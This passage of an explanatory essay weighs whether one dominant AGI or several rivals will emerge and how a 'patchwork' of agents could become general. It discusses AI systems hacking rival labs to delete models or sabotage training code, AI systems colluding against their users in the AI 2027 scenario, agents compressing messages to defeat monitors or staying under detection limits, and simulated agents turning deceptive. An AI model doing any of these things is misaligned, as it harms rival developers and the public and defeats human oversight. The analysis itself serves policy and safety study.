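Finally, Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was responsible for each risk, meaning who could deal with it, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts put most responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Those best able to reduce the danger would therefore often not suffer from it themselves, which gives them too little reason to spend money on prevention.

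Liability law is one way to correct this, because it makes a developer pay for damage to others. The law has to be clear beforehand to have that effect, because a company that doesn't know whether it will have to pay may assume it won't, and no payment could undo a permanent loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test for any proposed rule, since no user had ordered the attack and the victim had no part in the experiment. A rule that held only users responsible would leave nobody to pay. If several AGIs were involved, getting compensation would be even harder, because the victim might first have to show which system caused the damage.

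## One dominant AGI or several rivals

Courts can make an AI developer pay for damage only if someone is strong enough to enforce the judgment. An AGI far ahead of every other system might be beyond enforcement, and licensing and inspection rules would then bind it only as long as it, or whoever controlled it, chose to comply. In the literature, a *singleton* is a system, or a group of systems acting as one, that no rival can resist. A *multipolar* outcome is one with several AGIs of roughly equal power under different developers or states.

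A careful developer would need to act differently in each case. If the first developer to build AGI can keep the lead for good, alignment has to work on the first attempt, and every month spent on safety makes it more likely that someone less careful gets there first. If arriving three months late only means losing some customers, it is much easier to accept the delay, and people can learn from a faulty first AGI when they build the next. A world with several AGIs is not necessarily safer, though, because rivals would bring their own dangers.

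### How a small lead could become decisive

The case for one dominant AGI rests on *recursive self-improvement*, the loop of AI improving AI that would drive an intelligence explosion. Each improvement would make a company's AI better at producing the next one. If the loop runs quickly, the first company to start it could be very far ahead by the time its rivals start their own. It would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, and could use it before anyone caught up.

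The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He models a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of this work itself, each improvement increases the effort, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises as fast. Whether one project dominates then depends largely on how long it takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Two projects are unlikely to make that transition at the same time if it takes days or weeks, but many could if it takes decades. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting months or years could produce either one dominant project or several rivals.

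Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, took seriously the possibility that an AI rewriting its own code might double its abilities within hours, because processors perform billions of operations a second and neurons are far slower. At that speed, a one-week lead would be enough for one AI to become dominant, and the number of competitors would hardly matter.

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, reaches a similar outcome more slowly. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and gets ahead of the other firms. Chinese spies steal one of its models, but China has less computing power and does not catch up. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese systems collude against the people they serve and design a joint successor, which leaves one dominant AGI even though neither system defeated the other.

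A leader might also win without a sudden breakthrough. If each competitor gains resources in proportion to what it already has, the one that starts with the most gains the most and eventually overwhelms the rest. Human empires and companies stop growing partly because their members pursue their own interests and communicate slowly. Copies of one AI might have much less of either problem, so they could keep growing for longer.

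### Why rivals might keep up

Sceptics mostly accept that this could happen, but point out that many things must go right for the leader. Its AI must double in ability in much less time than its lead lasts. Each round of improvement must bring a sizeable gain, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. The leader must then turn intelligence into power before its rivals have gone through the same process.

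Training time is a serious obstacle to the fast version. A new model commonly takes three to six months to train, so a developer with a three-month lead would finish at most one round of training before its rivals began theirs. Today's models also think much more slowly than their chips run. They produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, because each fragment requires a vast number of processor operations. Even a very capable AI would have to wait months or years for more chips and power stations to be built.

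This limit may loosen, because an AI could improve the software around a model without retraining it, or learn continuously as people do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026, which suggests that useful rounds of improvement can already take less time than a full training run.

Knowledge also spreads between developers. Leading companies use similar methods, publish some of their research and hire one another's staff. A method is hard to keep secret when the people who understand it best can join a competitor or found one. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several top researchers were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine learning research and will first use its system to improve its own AI designs. Lilian Weng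 had just left Thinking Machines Lab, another startup, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2008. Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many small innovations spread across an economy, so no single project gets far ahead. His argument is much weaker if a few insights account for most progress. Hanson also doubts that separate AIs would unite. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, a survey article from Emerj, which studies business uses of AI, he says the world has always been fragmented because coordination is very hard. He expects civilisation to learn it too slowly for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale.

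A developer that got well ahead would still need a way to use its advantage, and most of the obvious ways are slow. Elections happen every few years. Buying up the world's chips or hiring away every competitor's researchers takes more money than even a very good product earns in a few months. Among people, intelligence is only loosely related to political or military success, though an AI might apply its intelligence more evenly across fields than people do.

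Hacking is the most likely way for one AGI to become dominant quickly. An AI that broke into a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or plant small errors in the training code that nobody would find for months. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI systems can already break into a company that isn't expecting them. A rival laboratory would be a harder target, especially if its own AI security engineers were only slightly weaker than the attacker, but nobody knows how well those engineers would do against a superintelligence. Any developer in a close race therefore has a strong reason to improve its security well before an attack.

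The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world for four years without becoming a singleton. Bostrom responds that a superintelligence might lack the qualities that held people back, such as aversion to risk, internal disagreement and unwillingness to kill on a huge scale. That is a fair reply if the AI is making the decisions, but the precedent is more reassuring if people still control it.

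Rivals can also combine against a leader. A developer that is 40% stronger than each of two competitors is weaker than the two together, if their strengths add up. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, warns that states with nuclear weapons could strike first if they believed a rival was close to taking over. The leader may therefore have less time to use its advantage than its technical lead suggests, and trying to use it would be extremely dangerous for everyone.

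### What a lead is worth

Much of the disagreement comes down to two lengths of time. Suppose that two developers follow the same exponential path, with one of them *L* months behind. If abilities double every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L* / *D*).

If abilities double every six months, a leader with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and a coalition of two rivals could match it. If abilities double every two weeks, the same lead contains six doublings, counting each month as four weeks. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 64 and would outweigh any plausible number of rivals combined.

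The next table applies the formula to actual leads between models in late 2026. The longest of the three doubling times is close to an estimate of the recent pace, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Lead | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 93 days | 1.5 times | 8 times | 100 times |
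| 177 days | 2.1 times | 57 times | 6,400 times |

An eight-day lead gives little advantage even if abilities double every two weeks. For that lead to become a 64-fold advantage, abilities would have to double every 32 hours, which is something like Yudkowsky's original picture.

If two developers are on the same exponential path, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor. Its relative lead grows only if the doubling time shortens as AI improves. Whether that happens depends on the returns to self-improvement.

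In a simple model of the returns, ability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*p*. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, each improvement helps less with the next, and the ratio between rivals' abilities gradually shrinks towards 1. With *p* = ½, ability grows roughly as the square of time. A developer with a three-month lead is four times as capable as its rival after six months in the loop, but only 1.3 times after two years and 1.1 times after five.

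If *p* is above 1, improvements come faster and faster. With *p* = 2, the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. Real capability would not, since chips or electricity would run out first, but the formula still shows how the lead changes as that date approaches. A year before the date, a developer three months ahead is 1.25 times as capable as its rival, so the two look nearly equal. The same three-month lead makes it 4 times as capable a month before the date and 13 times as capable a week before.

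Evidence from before AI did much of the research weakly suggests that returns fall, which would put *p* below 1. Developers have had to multiply their training resources for each further equal reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers has grown rapidly, so each researcher seems to contribute less. However, the number of transistors on a chip doubled regularly for decades, and AI that learns in new ways may not follow the old pattern, so it would be unwise to rely on *p* staying below 1.

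The calculation is also crude because being able to do tasks that are twice as long, or scoring twice as high on a test, does not make a system twice as powerful. A factor of 1.5 might be enough if the outcome of a war or a cyberattack depends on being slightly better, but a factor of 8 might not be if it depends on the number of chips and factories.

### How close the leading developers are

On public tests, the top three developers were very close in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. No company led on every test. The table gives results reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying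 model as Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long programming tasks (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Office work (AutomationBench) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research on a computer (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so the comparison wasn't perfect, but the best model for a given job could clearly change within days.

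These results are good evidence of the gaps between products but weaker evidence of the gaps between laboratories. Companies choose when to release a model, and they often release one soon after a competitor does. If one company held its best model back for three months and another for one, their releases could fall in the same week even though the first laboratory was two months ahead. In September, OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which it obtained with a model that nobody outside the company could use. The true gaps could be larger or smaller than the public ones, and they matter in a race towards self-improvement because laboratories use their private models for the research.

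### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models show roughly what developers outside the three leaders can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

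The lag between open and closed models depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the lag then grew by a day each day and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Kimi's position on the Intelligence Index changed more sharply. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55, three points behind the leader and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so anyone who concluded in October that open models had caught up would have been wrong within weeks.

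Other estimates are mostly in the same range. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months on its own index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that the strongest ones are too large for most people to run. The best one that fits on a single server is considerably further behind.

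Public tests may also understate how far followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions were public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a model that imitates a better one may learn its answers to familiar problems without acquiring all of its ability. In *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes a longer historical gap of 6 to 18 months.

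According to Mozilla, the length of the longest task that models could complete doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both trends continued, open models would make up a 4.4-month gap in about 11 months and then pull ahead. They are unlikely to pull ahead, because a follower can improve faster than the leader while it has something to copy, but loses much of that advantage as it catches up. Mozilla's figures show that open models have been catching up, but are very weak evidence about whether they could lead.

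### Distillation, and how a leader could stop it

Followers can copy a model without stealing it. In *distillation*, a developer collects the outputs of a stronger model and trains its own model on them. These outputs provide worked examples of good reasoning or code, which are much easier to collect than to discover. The developer can get them through an ordinary customer account.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of the catching up comes from distillation. In July, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3*, about an earlier Moonshot model, that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Kimi K3 was also the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and size alone explained many of its gains. Mowshowitz judged that it was at least four months behind the closed models, and more likely six, and that it probably performed better on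 tests than in practice.

If that is right, blocking distillation would slow the followers without stopping them. They would still have the published research, their own engineers and whatever chips they could get.

A follower can distil a model only if it can obtain the model's outputs. A company that used its best system solely for its own research would prevent rivals from distilling it, and they might not know how capable it was. The company would give up the revenue from selling access to the system, and competitors selling good models might then outspend it on chips. But a company that expected its AI to improve very quickly might accept that for a few months, which is all the dominance argument requires.

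### How much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody has yet fully automated AI development. Axios reported in August that people still chose research goals, checked results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said the singularity had begun. Anthropic thought Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

The forecasts of an automated coder showed that estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. None of these estimates directly measures how much faster AI itself improves. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.9 times as fast, because the experiments take as long as before.

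The overall pace of AI progress is more relevant, and Christiano thinks it may have roughly doubled over six to twelve months. If the doubling time for closed models fell from 5.5 months to 2.75, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 2.1 instead of 1.5, which is a real but not decisive change. Progress would have to become about 12 times as fast to cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to two weeks.

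Getting there would take between three and four more doublings of the pace, or roughly two to four years at one doubling every six to twelve months. It would take considerably less time if the doublings sped up. Nobody knows whether they will continue, and chip shortages are a good reason to expect difficulty sustaining them. Still, this seems the most worrying of the available trends.

When progress accelerates, open models that stay the same number of months behind the leading models fall further behind in ability. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, remarking that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". If the pace of progress doubles, a three-month gap represents as much progress as a six-month gap did before.

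Overall, the evidence from 2026 favours several rivals, at least for now. The leaders are close, the lead changes hands, and followers can reproduce most of what they see within months. But nearly all of this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of the research, and the case for a dominant AGI is about what happens once they no longer do. The calculation with *p* = 2 shows that a close race before then is compatible with either one dominant AGI or several rivals.

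### What researchers expected, and how many projects there were

Emerj asked 32 researchers with doctorates whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed. About 58% expected it to remain fragmented, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% said neither or both. Emerj did not date the survey, but AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024) dates a survey of 32 experts with identical forecasts to 2019. The answers therefore predate modern language models and the competition among three companies at the frontier.

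Eight of the 32 people surveyed probably gave no usable answer to this question. No whole number of people out of 32 rounds to 58%, but the published percentages fit 24 answers divided into 14, 5 and 5. Even a random sample of 24 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, and Emerj concedes in a companion article, *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, that people who believed in the singularity may have been more likely to respond.

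The question also mixed up several ideas. James Hughes, one of the respondents, thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with a Google AI or a Russian one. That is a reason to doubt a merger, but one of those systems could still defeat the others. Some respondents expected fragmentation because they thought general intelligence too difficult or uneconomic to build, so they were not predicting rival AGIs. Among those who expected unity, Roman Yampolskiy thought AIs would converge on the best algorithms and shared data, whereas Eyal Amir expected a winner to take all the data and the small companies to fail.

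People who expected fragmentation most often cited competition between companies and states. Nobody who expected AI to improve gradually also expected it to unite, and those who predicted unity tended to expect the singularity sooner. These groups are tiny, but the pattern matches the lead calculation.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries between June and September 2020. About half were in private companies, almost half were in the United States, and five were based in China. An earlier edition listed 45 projects in 2017, but most of the increase came from better searching, since the new method gives a figure of 70 for 2017.

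The count shows that many people in many places wanted to build AGI. It is a lower bound, because the researchers used public information and searched mainly in English, so they would have missed secret projects. It is much weaker evidence of who could win. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and two of the four largest, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts to simulate the brain that have no part in today's race. Anthropic, which led the Intelligence Index in November 2026, was founded the year after the count. A new company can evidently overtake most of an established field in five years, but it is unclear whether one could do so after self-improvement began.

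### What would change the odds

The most informative comparison is between how quickly AI abilities double and how far ahead the leading developer is. If abilities began to double every few weeks while the second-placed developer remained two or three months behind, one dominant AGI would become much more likely. If AI wrote nearly all of the code and made most of the research decisions, yet overall progress hardly sped up, that would suggest that chips and experiments strongly limit progress, which would strengthen the case for several rivals.

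Some changes would help a leader even without faster research. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. The company with the most users would have the best model, which would attract more users. Open-weight developers could not easily copy this, because they often do not see how people use their models. An early sign would be a widening gap on private tests, particularly for work where feedback is plentiful.

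Government decisions can also affect whether one AGI dominates or several compete. A government could create a dominant project by merging several companies, whatever the returns to self-improvement. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists export controls, the nationalisation of AI companies and a war over Taiwan among the events that could make either outcome more likely. It also predicts that longer timelines would help small developers by giving them more time to catch up.

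Hacking needs separate study because it is the quickest way to turn a small lead into a large one. Researchers could test whether a small lead is enough to break in by repeatedly having the best available model attack a laboratory defended by a model three months older. If the defenders usually won, an AGI would need a much larger lead to become dominant.

Developers already know when each major model finished training and when staff began using it for research. Outsiders could learn a good deal from these dates, which developers could give to an auditor in confidence if they did not want competitors to see them. If one company had been using a model internally for six months while everyone else compared products released a week apart, the race would be much less close than it looked.

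## General intelligence spread across many agents

A set of narrower agents from different companies might together do everything an AGI could, even though no company had built one. Comparing developers' best models would not reveal this kind of AGI. The idea is older than today's language models, and the people who developed it disagree about what the agents would be like and whether the group would be safer than a single system.

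### From AI services to patchwork AGI

In the 2010s, much of the writing about superintelligence imagined a single system that had its own goals and rewrote itself to become more intelligent. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, started instead from the services AI systems provide, such as translation and internet search. Drexler argued that research and development is also made up of tasks, so AI should gradually automate it, including the work of building new AI services. A collection of services that can produce any new service people ask for is generally intelligent in practice, although no single part of it is an AGI. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. According to his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same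 purpose as "general" in AGI.

Drexler thought that services would be easier to control than an AGI. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history and chemistry, but long-term plans would not help it turn one text into another. Separate systems would build the translator, so developers could test a stable product before releasing it. They would then have little reason to build a self-modifying AGI. Drexler still saw many risks, including agent-like behaviour that nobody designed and services that help malicious people.

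Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that its ideas were important but many of its conclusions doubtful. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) instead described a group in which each member would be generally intelligent, and all of them might start as copies of one AGI that its owner ran many times to get more work done. Ngo compares this group to humanity as chimpanzees might see it, because millions of people learning from one another were able to take over the world even though no single person was clever enough to do so.

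*AGIs as collectives* then asks whether such a group would be more dangerous than a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. The group might be easier to understand, because its members would have to send one another messages, and an operator could limit how much they sent. Donald Hobson, a commenter, objected that a tight limit would encourage the agents to compress their messages until they looked like random noise. A group might also be harder to retrain, because when the whole group fails it is hard to tell which member to correct. Members with different goals might make the group less single-minded, but competition among them could also push it towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo did not conclude that either arrangement was safer.

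Tomašev and colleagues built on Drexler's model in a December 2025 paper, which they have since revised. They are most concerned about a patchwork AGI that nobody planned. A developer who deliberately assembles an AGI from modules can at least add safeguards.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the idea of a single godlike machine almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising people, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the wider economy, but the accounting system still worked. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents, which could split into copies, divide a problem among themselves and recombine the results.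 They argue that training each model on human feedback would not be enough to manage this, and propose "institutional alignment", meaning roles and rules like those of a courtroom, which functions whoever the judge is.

Human history shows that groups can achieve more than their members could alone, but it is weaker evidence about which route AI will take. People had to organise partly because they could not enlarge their brains, whereas AI developers can train a bigger model.

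### How a network could become general

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the mechanism on a small scale with the example of a financial report. Agent A divides up the job and combines the results, Agent B searches for news and filings, Agent C extracts the figures, and Agent D analyses the trends.

The agents differ because their developers gave them different training, tools and *scaffolding*, the software around a model that guides it through a task. Scaffolding designed for accounting tends to make an agent better at accounting and worse at other things. As more specialist agents appear, combinations of them can do more jobs.

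In the example, Agent A divides the work, but Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could also form without a central coordinator, if agents could look one another up in a directory and buy the skills they lacked. Either way, the agents need common standards for communication. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol already connects models to data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. The spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

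A leading general model costs more than most tasks are worth, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates a market for specialists and gives people a reason to use the network. How quickly the market grows depends on what it costs to connect an agent to a company's existing work. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they spent years reorganising, and measured productivity suffered before it improved. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if common standards make connection almost free, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

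Dividing work also adds places where it can go wrong. Suppose that Agents B, C and D and the final summary are each correct 95% of the time, and that nobody catches any mistakes. Only 81% of the reports will be correct. With twenty such steps, the figure is 36%. A network with general ability would therefore need good ways of checking its own work, as well as a wide range of skills.

### Why tests of single agents could miss it

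Agent B's developer would correctly find that the agent searches competently but cannot analyse a trend, and Agent D's developer would correctly find the reverse. The agents can produce the report only once somebody connects them, and if they have different owners, there may be no owner who sees the whole network.

Testing every combination of agents beforehand is not feasible. A hundred agents can form about 3.9 million groups of four, and each group can divide the work in several ways. A better coordinator could also suddenly make the existing agents much more capable, without any new model for a regulator to examine. People might supply some of the skills the agents lack. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as moving equipment, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

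They suggest watching for several signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become harder.
- New partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability more often.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

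A sudden jump in ability would be more worrying if the group were also accumulating computing power or money.

The most convincing sign of general intelligence in a group of agents is that it solves problems no member can solve alone, but this takes a lot of work to check because each agent has to be given the same problems separately. Clusters of agents are easier to find from records of who contacts whom, but the agents that run a large company's payroll would also form a stable, busy cluster without being generally intelligent. It probably makes sense to use the records to decide which groups to test. Even then, there may be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds.

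### Four layers of defence and their costs

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade in controlled markets, with four layers of protection.

The design of the market comes first. One measure is to separate it from the open internet, so that agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways and a person approves important actions. But the market is valuable because it affects the outside world, and every useful channel is also a possible way for agents to get out. Human approval also takes a lot of labor. If agents proposed 10,000 actions an hour and each took 30 seconds to check, the operator would need about 83 people working at once.

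The market could require each agent to have a certificate showing that it resists attacks, and to renew the certificate as the tests improve. But safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may win its customers. The hope is that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this is a hard problem, because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

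The monitoring layer would track warning signs in real time, such as a surge in transactions between agents. Capable agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so the paper recommends changing limits that participants cannot see. Such limits would also burden honest businesses, which could not be sure how to avoid an interruption.

Regulation is the outermost layer. The law could treat a group of agents as a single entity that is liable for harm, much as it treats a company and its employees. A victim would then not have to show which agent caused the damage. But a central body would have to keep a register linking every agent to a legal owner, and enforce the rules. Powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might take over that body.

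Using several layers of protection helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same weakness defeats every layer, one in ten still gets through. That could easily happen if the monitors and the AI systems that judge disputes ran on the same model as the agents.

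A more basic problem is that the plan suits a market whose operator can refuse entry, but an unplanned network could form on the open internet among agents that never applied for a certificate. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens, and they acknowledge that many of their measures are not fully developed. Their best argument for trying is that it may be easier to observe and regulate dealings between agents than to understand how a single AGI works internally. Hobson's objection applies here, because that advantage disappears if people cannot read the agents' messages.

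### What theory and simulation add

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on machine learning, try to show mathematically that specialists have an advantage. They divide the world into *K* kinds of task, with a specialist for each and a router that sends every task to the right one. A general model has to learn a problem with *D* dimensions, roughly the number of ways in which its inputs can vary. The hardest specialist problem has only *d* dimensions. After *N* training examples, and leaving out constants, the specialists' error divided by the general model's error is

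*K* × *N*^(1/*D* − 1/*d*).

Since *d* is much smaller than *D*, the exponent is negative, so the specialists' error falls relative to the general model's as the number of examples grows. With ten kinds of task, *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, the specialists' error is 26% higher than the general model's after a million examples. The errors are equal at about 4.6 million examples, and after a billion the specialists' error is less than half the general model's.

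This result assumes that the router rarely makes mistakes and that the general model cannot discover for itself that its problem divides into simpler ones. Yet some large models already contain a router and specialised parts, in a design called a mixture of experts. The mathematics gives a good reason to exploit a problem's structure, but using separate agents is only one way to do that.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models coordination on its own. Agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer, like drivers at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents with no way to coordinate end up choosing at random and average 2.5 points. Agents that reliably take opposite roles average 4, which is 60% more, although no individual agent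 has become more capable.

The roles come from feedback. An agent that often goes first acquires a record of doing so. Other agents see the record and let that agent go first again, which strengthens the record. The strength of this loop is the product of how long records last, how well agents interpret them, how clearly the platform displays them, and how strong the shared conventions about roles are. If the product is below 1, differences between agents fade. If it is above 1, the differences sustain themselves, and roles may appear one by one or many at once, depending on the conventions.

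A monitor could detect this in advance, because differences between agents grow as the product approaches 1. They are twice their minimum size when the product is 0.5 and ten times their minimum size when it is 0.9. The platform's operator could also intervene by changing how agents are paired. Compared with random pairing, matching agents of opposite standing halves the feedback needed for roles to form, while matching only agents of the same standing prevents roles from forming.

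Taking turns at a bridge requires far less than general intelligence, and Puelma Touzel tested the theory only on simulated agents. Still, the model shows that a new reputation system or matching rule can change what a group achieves without changing any agent in it, so tests of individual agents would not detect the difference.

### What experiments and deployed agents add

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a group discussion inside single models. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and to DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base. Another AI model labelled the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to switch points of view, even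 after the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning.

They also tested whether this style improves answers. When they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in a smaller model, its accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, and the models' output began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective without any training in dialogue.

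The puzzle experiment is good evidence that something about this way of reasoning helps, but weaker evidence of a "society" inside the model. Kim and colleagues selected that feature deliberately, and conversational features picked at random improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than unrelated features did. The AI judge also made mistakes on transcripts of real debates with the names removed, matching 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Its accuracy on imaginary speakers can't be checked, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

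Evans and colleagues present this finding as support for their view that intelligence is social, and two of the three also worked on the experiments. I think it counts at least as much against patchwork AGI, because a model that can conduct the debate by itself needs other agents less.

There is much less evidence from deployed agents. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but only as an "embryonic" glimpse of what they expect. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that more than 770,000 agents registered there and about 90,700 of them (12%) were active during a three-week study, but these counts don't measure what the agents could do together.

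Ruan also describes an exercise in which twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking working agents and wrote up sixteen cases. The failures came from combining language models with lasting memory, tools and delegated authority. This is real evidence that these additions create new weaknesses, though Ruan's organisation promotes its own system for governing agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Another of Ruan's examples, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, comes from a simulated economy and is a different kind of evidence.

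None of this work tests the patchwork idea directly. In a direct test, researchers would give a network and each of its members the same broad set of tasks, then check whether the network met a standard for general intelligence that every member failed.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that one general model may become cheap enough to displace the specialists. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper, but the saving would have to exceed the cost of dividing the work and checking the results. Suppose a task costs $1 with a general model, or 25 cents with a specialist, of which 5 cents is coordination. If both models become twenty times cheaper and coordination does not, the general model costs 5 cents and the specialist route costs 6. Specialists would therefore stay competitive only if the cost of coordination fell nearly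 as fast as the cost of the models.

The leading models' results in November 2026 also suggest that choosing between them adds little ability. On the three tests of programming, office work and scientific research reported earlier, Anthropic's model averaged 65.3%. A router that picked the highest-scoring model for each test would have averaged 66.1%, and a gain of 0.8 percentage points is little reason to build a network. Routing individual tasks might help more, and a business could still save money by sending easy work to a cheap model.

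Drexler expected broad abilities to come from coordinating narrower systems, but a single language model can translate a contract, write software and explain a medical result. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so a division of labour may survive, but it now depends more on cost and convenience than on what a single system can do.

A related objection is that many agents are copies of a few models and so hardly make a diverse society. The replies are fairly good about ability. One copy with access to company filings and another that can run code can do together what neither could do alone. Evans and colleagues add that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can perform its role. But copies in different roles still share the same blind spots. If the underlying model misreads a certain kind of accounting entry, Agent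 C will make the mistake and Agent A may well approve it.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of expert systems should count as generally intelligent, because human intelligence is itself mostly brittle expertise in particular fields. Some people would disagree, however much the systems could do. Tasks that none of the specialists covers are a harder problem. Drexler's collection of services could in principle build a new specialist for such a task, but a network that could only combine existing skills would fail, and it would not qualify as AGI under the stricter definitions.

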